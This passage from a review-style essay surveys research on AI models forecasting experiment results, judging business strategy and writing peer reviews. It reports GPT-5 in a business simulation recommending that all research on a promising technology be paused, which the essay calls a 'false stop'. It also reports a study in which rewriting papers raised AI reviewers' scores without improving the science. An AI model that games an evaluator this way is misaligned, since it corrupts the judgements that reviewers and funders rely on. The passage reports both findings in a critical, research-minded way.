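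A model's forecast could be useful even when the model proposed the idea itself. When Kimi K3 tried to improve the score, it succeeded only 52% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 88% for Fable 5.1. Bansal and colleagues found no sign of self-preference, the tendency of a model to overrate its own output. On average, the models were only 0.01σ more optimistic about their own ideas than the other forecasters were, with a 95% interval from −0.06σ to +0.08σ.

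Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but 0.39 for dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. Some individual errors were large. On the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change that it predicted would lower the score, and Opus 5.5 predicted a drop of 1.29σ. The change instead raised the score by 1.00σ. A team with a new kind of project would not know in advance how accurate the model's predictions would be.

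More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest, while the two weaker models barely changed. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some of the remaining error is probably random variation that no forecaster could predict. But they also deliberately included bad ideas, which widened the range of results and made the ideas easier to tell apart, so the same model would probably have a lower R² on a set of proposals that their proposers all expected to work.

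### From a ranking to a decision

An R² of 0.49 can sound like half a success, but for choosing among many ideas it is better than that. Suppose the predictions and the results both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r, so that R² = r². If an idea's forecast is z standard deviations above the average forecast, its result will on average be r × z standard deviations above the average result. Among ten ideas, the highest forecast is typically about 1.54 standard deviations above average, and so is the best result. The expected gains, measured from the average idea, are then:

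- best idea: 1.54σ
- idea with the highest forecast: r × 1.54σ

The expected gain from the idea a model ranks highest, divided by the expected gain from the best idea, is r = √R², however many ideas there are. Opus 5.5 has an R² of 0.49, so its top choice should deliver about 70% of the best idea's gain, compared with 36% for Kimi K3's. With ten ideas, Opus 5.5's top choice should gain about 1.08σ, whereas an idea picked at random would gain nothing on average.

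This gain is measured from the average idea, so even the top idea may not be worth carrying out. If the average idea in a set of ten lowered the score by 1.5σ, the idea Opus 5.5 ranked first would still be expected to lower it by about 0.4σ. A team deciding whether to build anything at all needs to know the size of the effect as well as the ranking.

A team that sets a cut-off on the predicted sizes can reject many of its best ideas, even if the model's ranking is useful. Suppose the team runs only the ideas that Opus 5.5 predicts will gain at least 1.5σ. With a slope of 0.61, an idea that is truly worth +2σ gets an average forecast of about +1.2σ, which is below the cut-off. Forecasts vary around that average, and under the same bell-curve assumption, about two thirds of the ideas worth +2σ would miss the cut-off.

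Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have a slope below 1, so the slopes do not establish Bansal and colleagues' conclusion that all five models underestimate how much an idea will change the score. A forecaster is calibrated if the results average +1σ when it predicts +1σ, and likewise for every other prediction. With incomplete information, it cannot give every excellent idea an excellent forecast without giving the same forecast to many ideas that merely look excellent. Its forecasts for the most successful ideas will therefore be too low on average, as the five models' forecasts were. A forecaster that knows nothing about the individual ideas should predict the average result for all of them. Its slope would be 0, and it would still be calibrated.

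The exact relationship takes only a few steps. Call the actual change A and the predicted change P. The slope that Bansal and colleagues fitted, and R², are:

slope = cov(A, P) / var(A)

R² = cov(A, P)² / (var(A) × var(P))

Here var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity varies, and cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. If the forecaster is calibrated, the line that gives the average result for each prediction has a slope of 1, so cov(A, P) = var(P). Substituting this into both formulas gives var(P) / var(A), so a calibrated forecaster's slope equals its R².

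A calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49. Opus 5.5's slope was 0.61, so its forecasts were, if anything, a little too bold rather than too timid. When it predicted a change of 1σ, the real change averaged about 0.8σ in the same direction (R² divided by the slope, or 0.49 / 0.61). The same was true of the other four models, as the last column of the table shows.

If the model's forecasts were too close to zero, the team could correct them by dividing each one by 0.61. An idea originally forecast at just over +0.9σ would then pass the +1.5σ cut-off, but ideas with that forecast gain only about 0.7σ on average. The team would test some excellent ideas it would otherwise have rejected, along with many ordinary ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a false stop is compared with a false go. If the team has already decided how many experiments to run,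 it can avoid the problem by choosing the highest-ranked ideas.

### Forecasting with a track record

Bansal and colleagues tested models that had no earlier results to learn from. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* that a record of past experiments can improve forecasts much more than a better model or more reasoning can. They used 2,653 real experiments on building, training and running AI models, which had taken more than 171,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. They measured how well a model ranked untried changes with a rank correlation, where 1 is the correct order and 0 is no relationship. Across five research settings, giving the model records of earlier experiments in the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77.

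In one of those settings, Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models. With the records, all of them scored at least 0.64, higher than the best model's 0.62 without them. Raising one model's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level improved its score only from 0.61 to 0.65, but adding the records at the lowest level raised it to 0.89.

Records from other settings helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 across five settings where researchers trained models from scratch. They can also lead to wrong predictions. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of a training technique called Muon would improve a system named Nanochat, because similar changes had usually helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. A language model given a description of Nanochat and the change, but no records, predicted the loss almost exactly.

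An organisation that wants good forecasts about its own projects should probably keep records of how past projects turned out and the conditions they ran in. Those records will still be thinnest for the most unusual proposals, and they will lack results for projects the organisation rejected.

Forecasts have a modest practical effect when AI agents do the research. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave an existing AI research agent a model that chooses which experiments to run. The agent's average score on a set of machine-learning research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when that model could also run small pilot experiments. A pilot adds evidence that the model could not get from more reasoning about the proposal, and for many projects it would take few resources compared with building the whole thing.

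### Ideas that look better on paper

Many organisations judge a proposal by how promising it looks to experts, which can be a poor guide. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Each chose a topic and was randomly assigned one idea within it. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

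Other experts had already scored written proposals for the same ideas. The table compares the two sets of scores, which run from 1 to 10.

| Score | AI idea, proposed | AI idea, carried out | Human idea, proposed | Human idea, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

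The AI-written proposals scored higher than the human ones on every measure at first, but their scores fell much further once people had tried the ideas. All four differences in the size of the fall were statistically significant. The human ideas finished ahead, though by a margin small enough to be chance when each idea's scores were averaged. The study therefore shows that the AI's ideas had looked better than they were, but not that they were worse than the human ones.

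Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the proposals had often assumed the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Once there were results, reviewers could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run, or had not been compared with its obvious competitors. Six of the AI's plans also called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to assess the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusion.

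Scores given to the proposals also did little to predict which individual ideas would do well. The correlations between scores before and after the work ranged from −0.08 to 0.21 for the human ideas and from −0.32 to 0.17 for the AI ideas, where the lowest was for excitement. With only 24 AI ideas, −0.32 could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the more exciting proposals led to better research.

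The study's reviewers were people, so their mistakes are not evidence that a language model would make the same ones. But developers often judge AI advisers by how closely they agree with human reviewers. If the reviewers cannot tell which proposals will succeed, an adviser can agree with them perfectly and be just as wrong. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by training their system on experimental results. The reviewer study also used a 2024 model and ideas that a researcher could finish within three months, so the gap might differ for newer systems and larger projects.

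### Business judgement

Tests of business decisions have had fewer real outcomes to check predictions against. *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of 60 business models each. AI wrote the business models in one study, and competition entrants submitted them in the other. Language models compared pairs of businesses from the same industry and chose the one they judged more likely to succeed. The researchers varied the language model, the prompt and the role the model was told to play, such as founder or investor, and compared the resulting rankings with those of human experts.

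Single verdicts were unreliable because reversing the order of the two proposals could reverse the model's advice. *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, a research summary from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports how often a model chose the same business in both orders. In the first study, the best combination of model and prompt did so 80.9% of the time and the worst 42.2%. In the second study, the range was 29.9% to 78.1%.

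Combining many AI verdicts greatly improved agreement with the experts, and the combined scores had a correlation of about 0.67 with the experts' scores in both studies. Most of the improvement came from collecting more verdicts, and a smaller part came from using different models, roles and prompts. But the combined AI agreed with the experts on the best business in only five of ten industries in the first study and four of ten in the second. With about six businesses per industry, random picks would have matched in one or two. For an investor who will fund only one company, agreement on the top choice matters more than the overall correlation.

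Doshi and colleagues treated the experts' opinion as the standard, so their studies cannot show whether the businesses would have made money. Agreement with experts is reassuring only if the experts are good at predicting which businesses will succeed. In Wen and colleagues' study, the accuracy of experts' predictions in their own field was close to chance, although predicting a business's success is a different task.

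In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested decisions against outcomes by having 34 language models play Back Bay Battery, a teaching simulation in which the player manages a battery manufacturer for eight years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of the revenue and a new technology brings in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget. Sales of the old batteries start to decline around the fourth year, while the new technology needs several years of steady investment before it pays off. Allen and McDonald changed the names of the company, products and customers to stop the models from recalling published advice about the exercise.

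The score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology. Models from 2022 and 2023 did poorly. Several from late 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, beat the average of 249 MBA students who had played the game. But leading models from the middle and end of 2025, such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below both those models and the student average. They often made good profits from the old batteries but invested little in the new ones. GPT-5, for example, suggested pausing all research on the new technology "due to long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements".

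That is a false stop, at least in a simulation whose designers made the new technology succeed with enough investment. To check whether the models had simply misunderstood the aim, Allen and McDonald changed the instructions to emphasise the new technology. GPT-5 and two other leading models improved slightly but still did worse than the earlier models had with the original instructions. With the changed instructions, the earlier models spent too much on the new technology, and many lost so much money that they were fired in the simulation. An adviser's willingness to back a new project can therefore depend heavily on a sentence or two in the prompt.

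The simulation is a single case with a lesson built into it, and the students had been studying that lesson in class. In a different market, the new battery might never find customers, and GPT-5's caution would be correct. The low scores also depend on counting final revenue from the new technology as a third of the total. An owner who planned to sell the company soon might care mostly about profit and prefer GPT-5's results. The models Allen and McDonald tested are at least a year old, and later ones may behave differently.

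### Choosing the goal

AI systems are improving quickly at research when someone has already set the goal. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight machine-learning problems. They designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did the programming for all of them. The best human expert on each problem needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the strongest model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt by Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much.

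Jaffe and Sherburn also had models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions of the experiments and the results of earlier ones. The best models closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the last score and the most accurate forecasts that random variation would allow. If the trend continued, models would close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

A clear measure of success makes a large difference. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and described the aim only in general terms. The two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. In response, the models usually built their own tests of progress. People starting a real project often have to do the same, and may also discover that they were aiming for the wrong thing.

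Jaffe and Sherburn count choosing problems worth solving as part of good research judgement, but neither their test nor the others measured it. Bansal and colleagues had models predict whether a change would make a program better at recognising dog breeds, and Allen and McDonald decided how much profit and growth should count. In Wen and colleagues' study, annotators had to correct some examples because a high rate of successful attacks is good in a paper about jailbreaking and bad in a paper about preventing it. The forecaster received the corrected goal and predicted which method would do better. It could correctly predict which of two jailbreaking methods was more effective without considering whether anyone should develop either.

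## Automated peer review: judging soundness and judging worth

In peer review, researchers read a paper from their field and advise a journal or conference whether to publish it. They usually consider its soundness (whether the research is technically correct and the evidence supports the claims) and its significance (whether the problem and the answer matter). A team deciding whether to start a project faces similar questions, and asking whether a problem matters is close to asking whether the project should exist.

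Researchers have studied AI critics more closely in peer review than in any other setting. Several machine-learning conferences publish their submissions, reviews and decisions on the website OpenReview, so anyone can have a model review hundreds of papers and compare its reviews with the human ones. Conferences have also started using models on live submissions, because the number of papers is growing faster than the number of qualified reviewers.

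Peer review is still an imperfect stand-in for project-level critique. Reviewers usually see finished work, after the money has been spent, whereas someone judging a proposal has to forecast the results. Deciding whether to publish a paper also differs from deciding whether to fund the project, because a careful report of a failed idea can deserve publication even though nobody would have funded the work knowing how it would end.

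### The AAAI-26 pilot

The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review. Every paper also received at least two human reviews. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper.

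Earlier research had found that simply asking a model to review a paper gives poor results, so the team divided the work into stages. At each stage, GPT-5 received the paper, a specific set of instructions and the results of the previous stages:

1. **Story:** examine how the paper frames its problem, what gap in earlier work it claims to fill, and whether the evidence supports its main argument.
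2. **Presentation:** assess whether the paper is clear, well organised and easy for a researcher to follow.
3. **Evaluations:** inspect the datasets, measures, statistics and comparisons with other methods, running Python code if necessary.
4. **Correctness:** check the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables, again with the option of running code.
5. **Significance:** search the web for closely related work published at leading venues, and use it to assess the paper's novelty, its competitiveness and any missing comparisons.
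6. **Self-critique:** after combining the findings into a draft review, reread the draft against the paper, flag unsupported claims and factual mistakes, and revise it.

The significance stage covers less than its name suggests. A literature search can show that a result is new or that a rival method works better, but not whether the problem is worth solving, since a problem may be new because nobody has a reason to solve it. The story stage comes closer to judging this because it covers the choice of problem, but it mainly tests whether the paper's argument is coherent.

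The organisers also told GPT-5 not to give a score or recommend acceptance or rejection. Senior committee members read the AI review alongside the human ones and made the decisions themselves. The pilot therefore tested whether a model could write useful criticism, but didn't test how well it could judge whether a paper should be accepted.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each rating one human or AI review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored better on average than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their biggest lead was in identifying technical errors (+0.67), followed by raising points the reader had not considered (+0.61), suggesting improvements to the presentation (+0.54) and the research design (+0.49), and thoroughness (+0.48). Respondents found AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues (−0.38), contain technical errors (−0.22) and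 make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (−0.11).

Those averages come from different mixes of respondents. Authors gave 575 of the 2,009 responses about AI reviews (29%), but 2,500 of the 3,825 about human reviews (65%). If authors rated every review 0 and committee members rated every review 1, regardless of who wrote it, the AI reviews would average 0.37 points higher. When Biswas and colleagues analyzed the two groups separately, authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, so the mix of respondents does not explain the whole result. But the size of each lead is uncertain, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

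Of the committee members who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that reading the AI review had led them to judge or understand the paper differently. In 320 written comments about the pilot, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and overall impact poorly.

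A separate test pointed to the same weakness. Biswas and colleagues took 120 papers from the previous year's conference and had a language model insert errors of five kinds, producing 783 altered versions with one error each. They compared the full system's reviews with those produced by a single prompt. Another model judged whether each review explicitly identified the inserted error.

| Kind of error | Single prompt | Stage aimed at that kind | Final review |
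|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 53% | 45% |

The final review caught fewer errors of significance than of any other kind. It caught 69 of 154, while the significance stage had caught 82, so the system detected some of these problems and then left them out of the review. A team using a similar system on its own proposals could reduce this risk by asking separately whether the project is worthwhile and reading that answer on its own.

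Even a perfect score on this test would not show that the system can recognise a pointless project. The researchers created each error by changing a paper's text, so a paper that accurately described an unimportant problem would contain no errors to find.

Inserted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a review system that caught more than 70% of the contradictions a model had planted in papers' main claims. When they tried it on papers whose authors had withdrawn them because of a mistake, its reviews raised a problem similar to the stated reason for only 26%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics and some of the withdrawal notes were vague. The system ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and newer models may do better.

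### When human reviewers use language models

The AAAI pilot gave every paper an AI review, so it had no comparison group to show whether the reviews changed decisions. The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took part in a randomised experiment, though it tested a more modest use of AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies for human reviewers. The conservative policy banned language models. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge papers or draft reviews.

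The conference received 24,661 papers and had 17,886 reviewers. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29.4% of papers in the main track. The researchers randomly moved 1,686 of the other 16,877 papers to the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one.

| Outcome | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
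| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The differences in acceptance, scores and average confidence were small enough to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in acceptance rates extends about two percentage points either side of the observed half-point difference, so the policies could have had a small effect but not a large one. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy. Area chairs, who oversee each paper's review, also rated them slightly higher for quality (0.08 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5), but adjusting for length halved that difference.

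Some reviewers of the permissive-policy papers were working under the conservative policy, which would have diluted any effect. Kim and colleagues therefore also randomised reviewers who were willing to follow either policy, assigning 1,008 to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive. They could compare reviews from both groups for 940 papers. The average scores differed by 0.002 points, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.071, and the area chairs' ratings of review quality no longer differed.

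Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of respondents under the conservative policy admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified 52.2% of sampled reviews of conservative-policy papers as human-written, compared with 37.0% for permissive-policy papers. Detection software makes mistakes, but the gap suggests that the policies changed behaviour. The experiment therefore compared lower AI use with higher AI use and had no AI-free group.

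Neither policy allowed a model to judge a paper, so the results do not show what would happen if one did. Even so, 14.8% of respondents under the permissive policy had used a model this way, to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, and one survey respondent said that they may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Respondents were much more comfortable with conferences allowing models to edit text or explain a paper than with allowing them to assess its originality and significance.

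### What AI reviews emphasise

Several groups have compared the topics that AI and human reviews cover by sorting each criticism or compliment into categories and comparing the proportions. Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, did this for eight models and nearly 700 papers that the ICLR machine-learning conference had rejected between 2021 and 2024. They took the human points from the senior reviewer's summary explaining each decision, and filled in details from the individual reviews. A model then labelled each point by its target, such as the method or the experiments, and by the aspect it addressed, such as validity, novelty, clarity or impact.

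All eight models focused on validity, meaning whether the work was rigorous and complete. They praised papers for novelty but rarely criticised them for lacking it, whereas human reviewers did both. Unusual originality in the papers is unlikely to explain this difference, since the conference had rejected all of them. The models also listed a similar number of strengths and weaknesses for every paper, while the number of human comments varied.

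Overall agreement between the models and the human reviewers was low. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, raised 46% of the kinds of points that the reviewers raised, and 31% of the kinds it raised matched theirs. Human reviewers often disagree with each other too, so a mismatch does not prove that the model was wrong. Shin and colleagues compared only the kinds of points and did not check whether the points were correct.

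The category closest to project-level critique was the problem itself, which included whether the task deserves the research community's attention. The models gave it less attention than human reviewers did, mainly in the lists of strengths, where people were more likely to praise a well-chosen problem. Peer review may therefore contain fewer examples than expected of reviewers rejecting a paper because its question was not worth asking, which would limit what a model could learn from it.

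Newer models do not all share the older ones' emphasis. Teo and colleagues rebuilt Shin and colleagues' method and applied it to newer models. They measured the gap between AI and human emphasis with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if both divide their comments among the categories in the same proportions and grows as the proportions differ. For the aspects that reviews criticise, the results with the same simple prompt were:

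| Model | Divergence from human reviewers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.171 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.190 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.441 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.491 |

GPT-5.1 still put validity well ahead of novelty and was no closer to human reviewers than the much older GPT-4o mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were much closer. All the models had the same instructions, so these differences come from the models themselves.

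The instructions and the way a system divides up the work probably matter as well. Teo and colleagues tested three existing review systems that ran on OpenAI models and found divergences of 0.056, 0.087 and 0.432. The systems may have used different OpenAI models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the design. Still, it suggests that a team could get a broader review from a model with a narrow default focus by asking for one.

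*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found a different imbalance when comparing 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than people did, and GPT-5-mini's share was 20 percentage points lower. Several models devoted a larger share to reproducibility, meaning whether a paper gives enough detail for others to repeat the work. GPT-4.1-mini's share was 13 points above the human share.

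Much of the apparent disagreement with Shin and colleagues could come from how the two studies categorized comments. Shin and colleagues probably would have counted a complaint about missing experimental details as validity, because they had no separate category for reproducibility, as Li and colleagues did. Li and colleagues also gave the models a list of topics to consider, including novelty and significance, and asked them to label each comment by topic. A model with such a list is more likely to cover every item on it. In both studies, the models' criticisms leaned towards whether researchers did and documented the work properly, which is closer to an execution check than to project-level critique.

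When AI reviews discuss novelty, some systems call work novel much more often than others. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI review systems with human reviewers on 600 recent conference papers. SEA described the work as novel in 83% of its statements about novelty, compared with 62% for human reviewers. DeepReview did so in only 41%, described the work as not novel in 21%, and left the matter unclear in 35%. DeepReview was the only one of the five that searched the literature, which may explain part of its lower figure. A model that relies on the paper and its own memory depends mainly on the authors' claim that the work is new.

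These percentages are approximate, because only 42% of the statements that the researchers' software extracted as novelty claims passed a human audit. Most of the others were not judgements of novelty. The study's main novelty score also favours reviewers who tend to call work novel. Phan and colleagues checked each claim against earlier papers, so a claim that the work is novel gains support whenever the search finds nothing similar, while a claim that it is not novel needs the search to find the specific paper that had already done the same thing. SEA had the highest novelty score, above human reviewers, but that does not establish that it is the best judge of novelty.

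The results on soundness were more encouraging. Phan and colleagues pooled the flaws raised in any human or AI review, had a model check each one against the paper, and calculated what share each reviewer had found. The best system, Reviewer2, found 64% of the critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviews. The checker rejected only about 4% of the flaws Reviewer2 raised as invented, mistaken or unreasonable, but the true share is probably higher because the checker seldom rejected anything. A system could be very useful for finding mistakes even if it accepted the authors' account of why their work matters.

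### From criticism to a verdict

An adviser on whether to build something has to do more than list problems. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) asked three models to rate 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The papers were split equally among rejections, posters, and oral presentations, which the conference reserves for a small share of accepted papers. The researchers matched the groups by topic, removed any sign of the decision, and turned off web search. Their prompt asked about both correctness and significance. The table gives each group's median rating on a scale from 0 to 10.

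| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. Human reviewers also rated oral papers significantly higher than posters, but none of the models did. Reviewers had considered both groups good enough to publish, so the difference between them may depend more on how important or exciting the work is than on whether it is correct. The models could have separated accepted from rejected papers mostly by finding technical faults, which would have given them little basis for comparing two sound papers.

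The rating method may explain some of the gap. Each human figure averages several reviewers, so it can capture small differences, but each model gave a single rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, and none ever used 0 or 10. Rounding to 6 or 8 could have hidden a small difference in favor of the oral papers. Averaging several ratings from each model on a finer scale would be a fairer test. The conference's choice of oral papers also reflects discussions and limited space, and Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez caution that it is an imperfect measure of quality.

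The study's test statistics also allow an estimate of how well each reviewer separated accepted papers from rejected ones. The published values fit a comparison of 100 accepted papers with 50 rejected ones, rather than the 200 and 100 that the paper reports, so the tests may have covered only half the sample. On that assumption, if one picks an accepted paper and a rejected paper at random, the chance that the accepted one has the higher rating, counting ties as half, is:

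- 92% for the human average
- 79% for GPT-5.4
- 75% for Claude Opus 4.6
- 69% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ranking from a much larger comparison of 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers. Each paper had at least one human review and at least one that detection software classified as AI-generated. On the same measure, human scores reached 82% and AI scores 71%. People had submitted the AI-generated reviews as their own, so the committee saw both kinds before deciding.

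In both comparisons, human scores have an advantage that may not reflect better judgement. In the study of 300 papers, the researchers tested both sets of ratings against decisions that the human ratings had influenced but the models' ratings had not. At ICLR, committee members may have given less weight to reviews that read as if a model had written them. The decisions are also noisy. Phan and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 suggesting that up to 23% of acceptance decisions could change with different reviewers.

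Phan and colleagues scored reviews, not papers, and reported that only the scores of human reviews differed between accepted and rejected papers. Human reviewers found a larger share of the known critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, while the AI systems found about the same share in both. This is consistent with the finding that models rate accepted papers higher, because a system can find the same share of flaws in every paper and still give the worse papers lower ratings.

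Models also differ in how lenient they are. Gemini gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8, defined on the scale as a good paper that the conference should accept. Li and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B rated papers between 1.5 and 2.4 points higher than human reviewers on a 10-point scale, while GPT-5.4 rated ICLR papers about half a point lower. An organisation that approved every proposal scoring at least 6 could therefore make very different decisions depending on which model it used. It would need to try the model on past proposals first, or use the ratings only to rank proposals.

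### Research plans with a fixed goal

Reviewing proposals is closer to project-level critique than reviewing finished papers, but a study that uses proposals doesn't necessarily test whether the projects should exist. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, started with eight projects that experts had devised. For each project, a researcher who works on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote another. All four plans kept the expert's title, background and goal. Four senior researchers and two AI models then scored the 32 anonymous plans.

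The human reviewers gave the human-written and AI-written plans almost identical average scores, 3.52 and 3.51 out of 5. The AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, scored the AI-written plans about 0.9 points higher than the human-written ones. The gap was largest for clarity and structure, where the AI-written plans scored close to the maximum. It was smallest for whether the methods suited the scientific goal, which is arguably a better guide to whether a plan would work.

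The averages hide large differences between projects. The human reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, while the AI plans did best where the human plan was unusually thin. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the quality of the human plan and the AI plans' lead over it. Part of that correlation comes from how the lead is calculated, as the AI score minus the human score. If the AI plans had all scored the same, the correlation would have been −1.

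The reviewers scored each plan on its clarity, methods, resources and feasibility. None of those criteria covers whether anyone should carry out the project, and the researchers say they did not assess the ideas' novelty. A detailed and realistic plan for a pointless project could have scored 5 out of 5. To test project-level critique with the same method, researchers would have to vary the goals as well as the plans, and include some goals that experts consider not worth pursuing.

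### Whether conferences should automate review

Biswas and colleagues argue for combining human and AI reviewers, partly because reviewers are scarce. AAAI needed nearly three times as many committee members in 2026 as in 2025 and had to recruit less experienced people. AI reviews cost little, arrive quickly and, according to the survey, often find technical problems that people miss. Of the respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. The researchers list judging the significance of problems among the system's weaknesses.

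Baumann and colleagues argue the opposite, that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews at all. They think any automated system should first meet two conditions: it should preserve the variety of expert opinion, and authors should not be able to raise their scores without improving the science. They argue that current systems meet neither.

For the first condition, they measured how similar reviews were in wording and meaning. They generated AI reviews of 60 papers. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. The AI reviews also repeated stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. A second review that repeats the first adds little information, even if both are good.

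To test the second condition, Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each paper's source text and its AI review, and had it rewrite the paper without anyone checking the result. The scores AI reviewers gave rose by an average of 0.45 points. Baumann and colleagues attribute the rise to changes in style, which fits other evidence that AI reviewers favour AI-written papers. Any author could do the same, and no conference policy currently forbids it.

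These objections are much stronger against replacing human reviewers than against the AAAI pilot, which added one AI review to two or more human ones and so removed no human opinions. The AAAI system gave no scores, so authors had no AI score to inflate, though they could still have tried to make its comments more favourable. Reviews can also be similar because they identify the same real flaw. However, the difference between AI and human reviews, measured against the variation between papers, was larger when the researchers looked only at weaknesses and questions. Among reviews actually submitted to ICLR 2026, the difference was small, with an average similarity across papers of 0.486 for AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest.

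Researchers are divided on AI peer review, and their answers depend on what they are asked. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews. When Kim and colleagues asked ICML 2026 participants about a trial of clearly labelled AI reviews alongside human ones, 53.9% supported some version of it and 29.9% were opposed. Most supporters wanted authors to choose whether to take part.

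Neither side has shown whether AI reviews lead conferences to accept better papers. The AAAI survey measured whether people liked the reviews, and Baumann and colleagues measured whether the reviews were varied and hard to manipulate. A direct test would add AI reviews to a random half of submissions. Several years later, experts would reassess the accepted and rejected papers without knowing which had received AI reviews. Peer review suits such a test because rejected papers, unlike projects that never started, can still be read.

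## Whether a model will object, and whether it will stop

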